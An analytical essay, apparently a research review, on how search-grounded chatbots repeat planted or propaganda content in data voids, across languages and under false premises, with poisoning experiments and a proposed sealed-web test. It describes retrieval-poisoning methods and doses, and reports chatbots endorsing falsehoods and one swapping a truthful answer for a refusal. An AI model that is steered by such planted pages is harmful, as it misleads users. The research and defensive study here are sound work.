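Users began sharing strange answers from AI Overviews just after Google made the feature available to everyone in the United States. The Journal (2024) reports that the overview about eating rocks credited the advice to geologists at UC Berkeley, cited a fictional doctor and suggested hiding rocks in ice cream or peanut butter. The text came from the satirical website The Onion, but the overview cited ResFrac, a company that had copied it onto its own site. Many other screenshots in circulation were fake, but Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that this one was real.

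Liz Reid, the company's head of search, explained the error in Google's *AI Overviews*. She called the question a data void because practically nobody had searched for it before the screenshots spread, and few pages took it seriously. Google had designed the overviews to show only information that top web results supported. Here those results included a joke, which the overview repeated. A capable language model could probably have answered "none" without searching, but this design made the answer depend on the search results. The Onion wrote its article for human readers, so it was not planted content, but a planted page would have had equally little competition.

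Obvious facts may be especially prone to this problem because nobody needs to write them down. For example, a medical website has no reason to state that the recommended daily intake of gravel is zero.

A data void explains the advice to put glue on pizza less well. Plenty of cooking sites discuss pizza, and Google blamed that answer on jokes in discussion forums, not on a data void. Some of the odd answers came from joke comments posted about ten years earlier, according to MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results*. Google also said that a few overviews had misread the pages they used, which can happen even when many good pages exist.

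Google reported more than a dozen technical changes in response. Its overviews would appear less often for nonsensical questions, use less satire, and rely less on user-written posts where these could give misleading advice. Google also tightened the rules for health questions. These changes target jokes and silly questions, so they offer less protection against a serious-looking page that answers a reasonable question. In 2026, Google's overviews debunked most of the propaganda stories in NPR's test, but another overview that year described Germain's invented hula-hooping police officers as real.

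### A famous person and an unknown villa

A question about a famous subject can also have no coverage if it asks about an invented detail. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, spread stories that Ukrainian officials had spent Western aid on villas, yachts and sports cars. Three of the stories claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought a hotel and casino in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany called Tenuta il Palagio, and a superyacht called My Legacy. Sadeghi reports that when NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about the corruption stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites, but doesn't give a rate for these stories alone. In NewsGuard's July 2024 audit, chatbots repeated Storm-1516's stories about 32% of the time.

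Thousands of reliable articles discuss Zelensky, but before the campaign none had a reason to mention him together with that villa. Journalists don't list everything a president hasn't bought. For a question that combines a person *A* with a detail *B*, the number of pages that cover both can't exceed the number that cover the less familiar of the two:

pages(*A* and *B*) ≤ min(pages(*A*), pages(*B*))

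The number can be zero even when both are famous. A chatbot may partly get around this by using broader search terms than the user's, which could find, for example, a report on the whole campaign of corruption stories.

Fact-checks can fill the gap with accurate coverage. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that chatbots begin to cite debunks as they appear, and the German broadcaster DW reports that chatbots fail more often on new, fast-spreading falsehoods.

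However, a chatbot's answer doesn't always reflect a published denial. Denmark rejected the story of the dead pilot two days after the missile strike, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Denmark denies Russian claims of F-16 instructor killed in Kryvyi Rih strike*. Three months later, four Nordic fact-checking organizations asked chatbots in Danish whether a Dane had died in the attack on the "Krivoy Rog" aviation school. Copilot said yes, and its only source was the Pravda network's Danish site, according to Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025). ChatGPT said that reports conflicted. The question's Russian-based spelling of the city's name, rather than the Ukrainian-based "Kryvyi Rih" used by the Kyiv Independent, may have steered the search toward Russian material, but the fact-checkers didn't test another spelling.

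### Old and new conspiracy theories

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) compares how chatbots handle old, thoroughly debunked conspiracy theories and new ones. If coverage of the general subject were enough, they should handle the old ones better. The researchers asked seven AI chat systems, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, 5 to 15 questions about each of nine conspiracy theories. People had discussed five of the theories online for at least 15 years. The other four concerned events of 2024, and some were only days or weeks old when the team collected the answers late that year.

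| How the chatbots typically responded | Old theories | Emerging theories |
|---|---|---|
| Countered with facts and pointed to reliable sources | 9/11 as an inside job, Obama's birthplace, chemtrails | Democrats created Hurricane Milton |
| Countered with facts, but pointed to sources less often | The "Great Replacement" of white populations | Haitian immigrants eating pets |
| Did both much less consistently | None | The 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump was staged, Trump rigged the 2024 election |
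| Presented several theories as possible | The assassination of John F. Kennedy | None |

The two theories about Trump fit the expected pattern, but Hurricane Milton and Kennedy do not. The hurricane claim was new, but a model can reject it from the general knowledge that nobody can create a hurricane, whereas general knowledge can't establish whether a particular shooting was staged. Kennedy's assassination has had sixty years of coverage, but much of it disputes the official account, and FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that the answers reflect questions that are still open. This suggests that the answers depend on whether existing knowledge settles the particular question, not on how old or famous the subject is.

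The comparison can't separate coverage from the safeguards that companies add to their products. Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, especially on politics, and those answers show little about what information it had. The chatbots' answers were most disapproving of the Great Replacement and the story about Haitian immigrants, perhaps because both are racist. The researchers also classified how the chatbots responded, not whether each answer endorsed the theory. The models are now about two years old.

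### When chatbots reject the question

A chatbot doesn't need a page that answers the exact question if it can tell that the question rests on something false, and loaded wording can even help. In the study by FitzGerald and colleagues, chatbots countered the conspiracy theory in 78% of answers to leading questions, such as why the CIA killed Kennedy, and in 73% of answers to neutral ones. Chatbots also generally did well when the Nordic fact-checkers asked loaded questions, such as why Ukraine had started the war against Russia. In Guerra's experiment, the gaps around loaded conspiracy questions were the hardest to fill.

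Other evidence points the opposite way. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased ones, and 24% when the user demanded material to support a pro-Russian view. But these figures count citations, and a user who asks for such material is likely to get more of it whether or not the chatbot endorses that view.

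Chatbots have much more trouble when the false premise is subtle. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* describes a test that changed one detail in questions about real news. For instance, reports gave the makeup of a group of nine people killed in an avalanche, but the question asked about the six survivors. The four models tested scored 88–96% on accurate questions and 19–70% on altered ones.

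| Model | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Each question had six options, including one for insufficient information, so random guessing would be correct about 17% of the time. Grok often found the right facts without pointing out the error, while Claude often pointed out the error and then chose a wrong option.

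No one had planted anything, but the chatbots could still go wrong using accurate reporting. A small change to a question about a well-reported event meant that the reporting didn't answer it. The questions were multiple-choice and covered recent news, so the scores don't show how often a subtle premise would mislead a chatbot about an established fact. They do suggest that chatbots may not treat an ordinary-looking mistake with the caution they show toward a notorious conspiracy theory.

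### The same claim in another language

A user can also move from good coverage to poor coverage by asking the same question in another language. The model may be less able to use its own knowledge in that language as well. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, without web search, on 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages. Every model did best in English. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. The small model Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, although the average gap across all models and languages was only 0.046.

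Ahmad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-3B's internal activity, and it separated true claims from false ones in Arabic with a score of 0.871. The model held most of the information but didn't use it when judging the claims. The same fact can therefore be established for a model in English but not in Arabic.

Audits of chatbots have also found differences between languages. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report a NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. With neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state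 news agency.

| Subject of the false claims | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

The subject made a larger difference than the language. Chatbots repeated claims about Taiwan in English more often than claims about the West in Mandarin, and three of them, including ChatGPT, did worse in English than in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets report local Taiwanese news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. But Taiwan's own press covers its politics in Mandarin, so state media may be crowding out existing reliable pages in that language. The test used only five claims per subject, so the difference may also be because the Taiwan claims were more believable.

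More coverage in a language doesn't guarantee better answers. In NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025), the failure rate exceeded 50% in Russian and Chinese. French had the lowest rate, 34%, which was below the rate for English, according to NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025). These rates count refusals and other non-answers as failures, so they don't show how often the chatbots repeated false claims.

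#### Well-documented facts mostly held up

Language made less difference when the questions concerned thoroughly documented facts. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes an audit that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One question was whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86–95% correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright, though in 5–19% of cases they treated a clear fact as a matter of perspective.

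The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms in 29% of its Russian answers, or two of seven answers if the audit asked each question once. The amount of text online can't explain this difference, because there is much less in Ukrainian than in Russian. The kind of text may explain it, or the company's own choices. Such choices can matter a lot. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers, and once generated a truthful answer about Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal.

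Other audits found that the language of a question changed chatbots' sources more than their conclusions. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) asked five chatbots the same four questions in Latvian and Russian. Kremlin-linked sources appeared mostly in the Russian answers, but in both languages every chatbot rejected the claim that fascism was returning to the Baltic states. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between answers in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, even in the sources. All five languages have large, independent news industries, so this result may not hold for smaller languages.

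The Nordic fact-checkers tested chatbots in smaller languages. Källkritikbyrån reports that the chatbots repeated propaganda and linked to Pravda sites less often than in NewsGuard's English-language audit, although Sadeghi cites the Nordic work as evidence that chatbots are particularly likely to cite the Pravda network in smaller languages. The two audits used different questions, so the lower rates don't show that chatbots are safer in Nordic languages.

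A chatbot may also search across languages. In the news test, accuracy was 79% for Hindi and 89–91% for the other five languages, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi outlet when answering in Hindi. This caused errors when the figure on an English page differed from the one in the local report. For an established fact, searching across languages would probably help, because it would find reliable pages that don't exist in the user's language.

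### Does working around a fact change it?

Working around an established fact takes less planted content than contradicting it when no reliable page answers the narrower question and general knowledge doesn't settle it. A single planted page may then be enough, as in some of the invented voids. Much of this advantage disappears if the false premise is famous or obviously absurd, although the rocks example shows that a product tied closely to its search results can still miss an absurd one.

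Someone still has to give users a reason to ask the narrow question. Storm-1516's corruption stories spread so widely that members of the US Congress repeated them, but publicity on that scale also attracts fact-checkers, whose articles then compete with the planted ones.

Working around an established fact usually doesn't count as changing the chatbot's answer about it. The false claim about the villa contradicted nothing that reliable sources had already reported, so repeating it filled a gap in what had been written about the president. It may still give the reader a false impression of him. The rock answer is a partial exception, because advice to eat rocks contradicts an established fact, though only people who asked an unusual question saw it. DeepSeek's Russian answers come closer to changing an established answer, since they responded to direct questions about documented events, but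 the audit doesn't show that planted content caused them.

A proper test would ask a chatbot both the plain question and the narrow one, before and after someone published a false page. The page would have filled a gap if only the narrow answer changed, but if the plain answer changed too, it would have overridden the established fact in the chatbot's answer. FitzGerald and colleagues paired neutral and leading questions, but they varied the asker's attitude, not the coverage available to answer the question.

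## Can the two amounts be compared on one scale?

The two amounts can't yet be compared on one scale, because nobody has tried both to fill a gap and to overturn a well-covered answer in the same experiment. Guerra and colleagues call this comparison important but give two reasons why it is challenging. Success varies widely between topics even within data voids, so if a void and a well-covered topic gave different results, researchers couldn't tell whether the coverage or the topic caused the difference. The comparison could also do harm, because researchers would have to publish falsehoods about subjects such as vaccine efficacy.

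Zhu and colleagues avoided that harm by keeping their false documents off the public web, but their test therefore skipped retrieval from it.

### A contest between false and accurate pages

The closest thing to a common scale comes from a simulation in *Data Void Exploits* (Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), in which a "disinformer" competes with a "mitigator". Each has a fixed stock of pages and can add one per turn. A side's score is the sum of 1/rank over its pages in the search results, so a page in first place counts 1 and a page in tenth place counts 1/10.

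Each page also has a cost, which rises with its influence. The researchers measured influence by PageRank, a score from 0 to 1 based on the links pointing to a page, and set the cost at *e* raised to that score. Even the most influential page therefore costs only about 2.7 times as much as one with no influence. The real difference is probably much larger, because Liu and colleagues paid about a dollar per post, and 2.7 times that amount wouldn't buy coverage in a major newspaper.

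To create a void, the researchers took two opposing subjects on Wikipedia, such as rationalism and empiricism. Each side received the pages that linked to its subject but not to the other. The researchers removed all these pages, and the two sides then put them back one at a time. The table shows the scores after all the pages were back. Its last row uses real web pages about Nellie Ohr, who was little known until promoters of a conspiracy theory about the Trump–Russia investigation began spreading her name in 2017.

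| Disinformer vs. mitigator | Pages | Final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative vs. procedural programming languages | 32 vs. 39 | 3.04 vs. 1.36 |
| Optimism vs. pessimism | 119 vs. 133 | 3.42 vs. 2.69 |
| Rationalism vs. empiricism | 58 vs. 117 | 3.04 vs. 2.70 |
| Classical vs. Keynesian economics | 240 vs. 90 | 1.41 vs. 4.97 |
| Ohr conspiracy theory vs. debunking | 13 vs. 19 | 1.71 vs. 2.61 |

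In all four Wikipedia contests, the side with fewer pages finished ahead, so the number of pages is a poor measure of strength, at least in ranked search results.

The order of publication mattered most early on. In the first half of the Wikipedia contests, publishing the most influential pages first beat the other strategies 95% of the time. In the Ohr case, the same strategy would have put the debunkers ahead for more of the early turns than the actual order of their pages did.

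Mannino and colleagues ran a similar contest in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that search engines use to answer questions directly. Each side added facts to make its answer look more likely. In one example, the competing answers were *Argo* and *The Town* as a film directed by Ben Affleck. The quality of the available facts mattered more than the strategy. In two of the four contests, the mitigator had weaker facts and could barely overtake the disinformer, whatever order it added them in.

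The simulation doesn't show how many false pages it takes to overturn a fact. The "disinformation" in the Wikipedia and knowledge-graph contests was an arbitrary label, not a false claim, and every contest started from a void. The same method could start with accurate pages in place and count how many opposing pages it takes to outrank them.

### How much accurate content protects an answer?

Mannino's score gives more weight to pages that rank higher. With ten results, the first two pages score 1.5 together and the other eight score 1.43, so two accurate pages at the top would outscore eight false ones below. This measure suits a person reading down a list, but a language model can read all the pages it receives, and Zhu and colleagues found that their order hardly mattered.

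Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, also found no significant effect of order. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten stored Google results with pages promoting a particular product or service. An answer counted as a failure only if it recommended what the pages promoted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4% of cases.

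In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, the failure rate was 39% with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three, even though the other seven results were genuine. Those seven covered the subject but probably contained little about the promoted product, so they couldn't contradict the claim the way pages about an established fact would.

In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead kept one unreliable page and varied the amount of genuine material around it. When they forced GPT-4.1-mini to search three times, 49.9% of tests produced the kind of harmful answer the page encouraged, compared with 36.7% when they forced nine searches. Each search returned five genuine results, so tripling the genuine results cut the failure rate by only about a quarter. When the model could decide how often to search, the rate stayed near 74% whether the limit was three, six or nine, because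 it often stopped searching early.

Genuine results don't always refute a false claim. One of the questions asked for evidence that "Neurozap", an invented migraine drug, damages the liver, and real pages can't show whether it does. None of these experiments establishes how many accurate pages make an answer safe. They suggest that the amount of reliable writing on a subject matters less than how much of it reaches the model and addresses the particular claim.

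### An example with invented numbers

All the values in the table are invented. It multiplies the chances of clearing each hurdle, for a gap on the web and for an established fact, and treats the chatbot's decision to search as a separate step.

| Hurdle | Void | Established fact | Void ÷ fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot searches | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 |
| The search retrieves the planted page | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
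| The chatbot uses the page | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| The answer endorses the claim | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| **False answer** | **0.32** | **0.0008** | **about 400** |

With these values, one page produces a false answer 32% of the time in the void and 0.08% of the time for the fact. Retrieval makes the largest difference, a factor of 12. Retrieval and the decision to search together account for a factor of 57, and how the model treats the page accounts for the remaining factor of 7. Other values could change this order. If the chatbot searched on only 1% of questions about the fact, the decision to search would make the largest difference, a factor of 95.

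The example can also give a rough dose. Suppose that the user turns search on, which removes the first hurdle. One page then succeeds with probability *p* = 0.336 in the void and 0.004 for the fact. If pages succeed independently of each other, the number needed for a false answer half the time is

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*)

This gives 2 pages for the void and 173 for the fact. The second number depends heavily on the guesses. If retrieval were ten times as likely, 17 pages would be enough, but if endorsement were a tenth as likely, it would take 1,733.

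The assumption of independence is also doubtful. It fits the results from Chen and colleagues fairly well. Given their rate of 39% with one source, it predicts 63% with two and 77% with three, and they observed 55% and 77%. But its predictions are much too high for the open-source research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested. Given the rate of 54.7% with one document, it predicts 79% with two and 91% with three, while the observed rates were 59.5% and 61.0%. If planted pages about an established fact behave like those documents, even thousands may not be enough.

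### Why published rates can't fill in the table

Replacing the invented values with published ones would not fix the example. Multiplying Guerra's 31% by Zhu's 54.7%, for instance, gives 17%, but this number has no clear meaning. Both rates already include retrieval, so the product counts it twice.

Researchers also choose their test cases differently. Dong and colleagues kept a question only if a small model answered it safely without the unreliable page but was misled with the page. Of 318 candidate questions about misinformation, 60 (about 19%) passed. Dong and colleagues' failure rates therefore apply to questions already known to be vulnerable, whereas Guerra and colleagues kept their voids without knowing which would work.

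Multiplying the two rates can give the wrong result, even when both come from the same set of topics, if retrieval and endorsement are correlated. Suppose that search engines retrieve the page 90% of the time for half the topics and 10% for the other half, and that chatbots endorse the retrieved claim at the same two rates. Both rates average 50%, which suggests a false-answer rate of 25%. If the topics with high retrieval also have high endorsement, the true rate is 41%. If they have low endorsement, it is 9%. A breaking-news rumor might be easy to retrieve and often endorsed, while a notorious conspiracy theory might be easy to retrieve but rarely endorsed.

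### A fair test

A sealed copy of the web would solve both of the problems that Guerra and colleagues describe. Nobody outside the experiment would see the falsehoods, and researchers could remove the coverage of a topic instead of switching to a different one, much as Mannino and colleagues did with Wikipedia. The test could work as follows:

1. **Choose the facts.** The researchers select facts that every model answers correctly without searching, and write one plausible false answer for each.
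2. **Vary the coverage.** They find the pages that support each fact and keep all of them, 10%, 1% or none.
3. **Vary the dose.** At each level of coverage, they add 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 planted pages to the search index, keeping the kind of site the same. The runs with none show how often the model makes the mistake anyway.
4. **Ask the question.** Several models answer it several times, both with search optional and with search forced.
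5. **Record each hurdle.** The main outcome is endorsement, but logs would also show whether the model searched, retrieved a planted page and used it.

The test would find the smallest dose that produces a false answer half the time at each level of coverage, and comparing those doses would give the missing ratio. Multiplying the results for each hurdle would also be valid, because the same runs would measure all of them. With 35 facts, five models and five runs per condition, the test would need 21,000 answers for each search setting. That is feasible, since Shah and Ozgur collected 70,440.

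Removing pages from the web doesn't remove the fact from the model, so the no-coverage condition is not a complete data void. A model that has learned the boiling point of water can still give it when a search returns nothing. The test would need a second set of facts, all invented, in the same sealed web, some with many supporting pages and some with none. Comparing the invented facts with the established ones would show how much protection against planted content comes from the model's prior knowledge and how much from the supporting pages.

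#### How many topics would it need?

Suppose that, at a certain dose, a chatbot endorses the false claim on 30% of topics without coverage and 5% of topics with it. Each topic counts once, as a yes if the chatbot endorsed the claim in at least half of its runs. The number of topics needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

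Here *p*₁ is 0.30, *p*₂ is 0.05 and *p̄* is their average, 0.175. The result is about 35 topics per group, or about 43 with a common correction for small samples. Distinguishing 30% from 15% would take about 120 per group. If each topic appears in both groups, as in the fair test, roughly 30 to 40 topics in total would be enough to distinguish 30% from 5%, instead of 70.

More answers about the same topic can't replace more topics. Four topics with nine answers each would supply 36 answers, but all four might happen to be easy targets. In Guerra's experiment, the correlation between answers about the same void was 0.366. By a standard approximation, the nine answers about each void carry as much information as

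9 / (1 + 8 × 0.366) ≈ 2.3

independent ones. Even an unlimited number of answers about one void would be worth only about 2.7. Repeated runs are still useful because they make each topic's yes or no more reliable.

Finding enough topics takes a lot of work. Guerra and colleagues say it would be difficult to go far beyond their 56 voids because each one takes a lot of manual work to build. Established facts may be easier to collect, since textbooks and exam questions already contain thousands, but researchers would still have to find the pages that support each one.

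### Where could researchers run it?

Several test environments from 2025 and 2026 have some of what the fair test needs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, built a terabyte-scale sealed collection with fixed search settings, so the same query returns the same results each time. *AgentHeal* (2026) describes an artificial web of 161 sites with its own search engine. Each competing version of a document contains a different value, so the value in an answer shows which version the agent used. The fair test could use the same method to trace false answers to particular planted pages.

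| Environment | What it offers | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A large sealed collection and repeatable searches | Planted text goes straight into the search results, so it competes for rank but not for retrieval |
| *AgentHeal* | A complete small web with traceable answers | Established facts, because the documents are invented |
| Shah and Ozgur | Matched runs with and without a false article | Established facts, and competition for first place in the results |
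| Dong and colleagues | Real search results and 17 models | The retrieval hurdle, because the page is always in the results |
| Chen and colleagues | Real search results, 13 models and endorsement as the outcome | The retrieval hurdle, and false claims about established facts |

The collection from Wang and colleagues is probably the best starting point. Researchers would need to add the planted pages to its index, so that a search could miss them, and remove accurate pages in stages. They could then check how realistic this sealed setup is by repeating Guerra's experiment in it, since the pages from that experiment are public. If the success rates were very different from those on the live web, the setup's results for established facts would be hard to trust.

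None of these environments reproduces a commercial search engine's ranking, which depends on private information about sites. They also leave out most of what a finished chatbot adds, such as its rules for when to search and which sources to prefer. Dong and colleagues excluded commercial search products because their method needs access to the search tool, but they note that the companies' own testers could use the method. A company that runs both a search engine and a chatbot, such as Google, could come closest to a fair test by using a private copy of its index.
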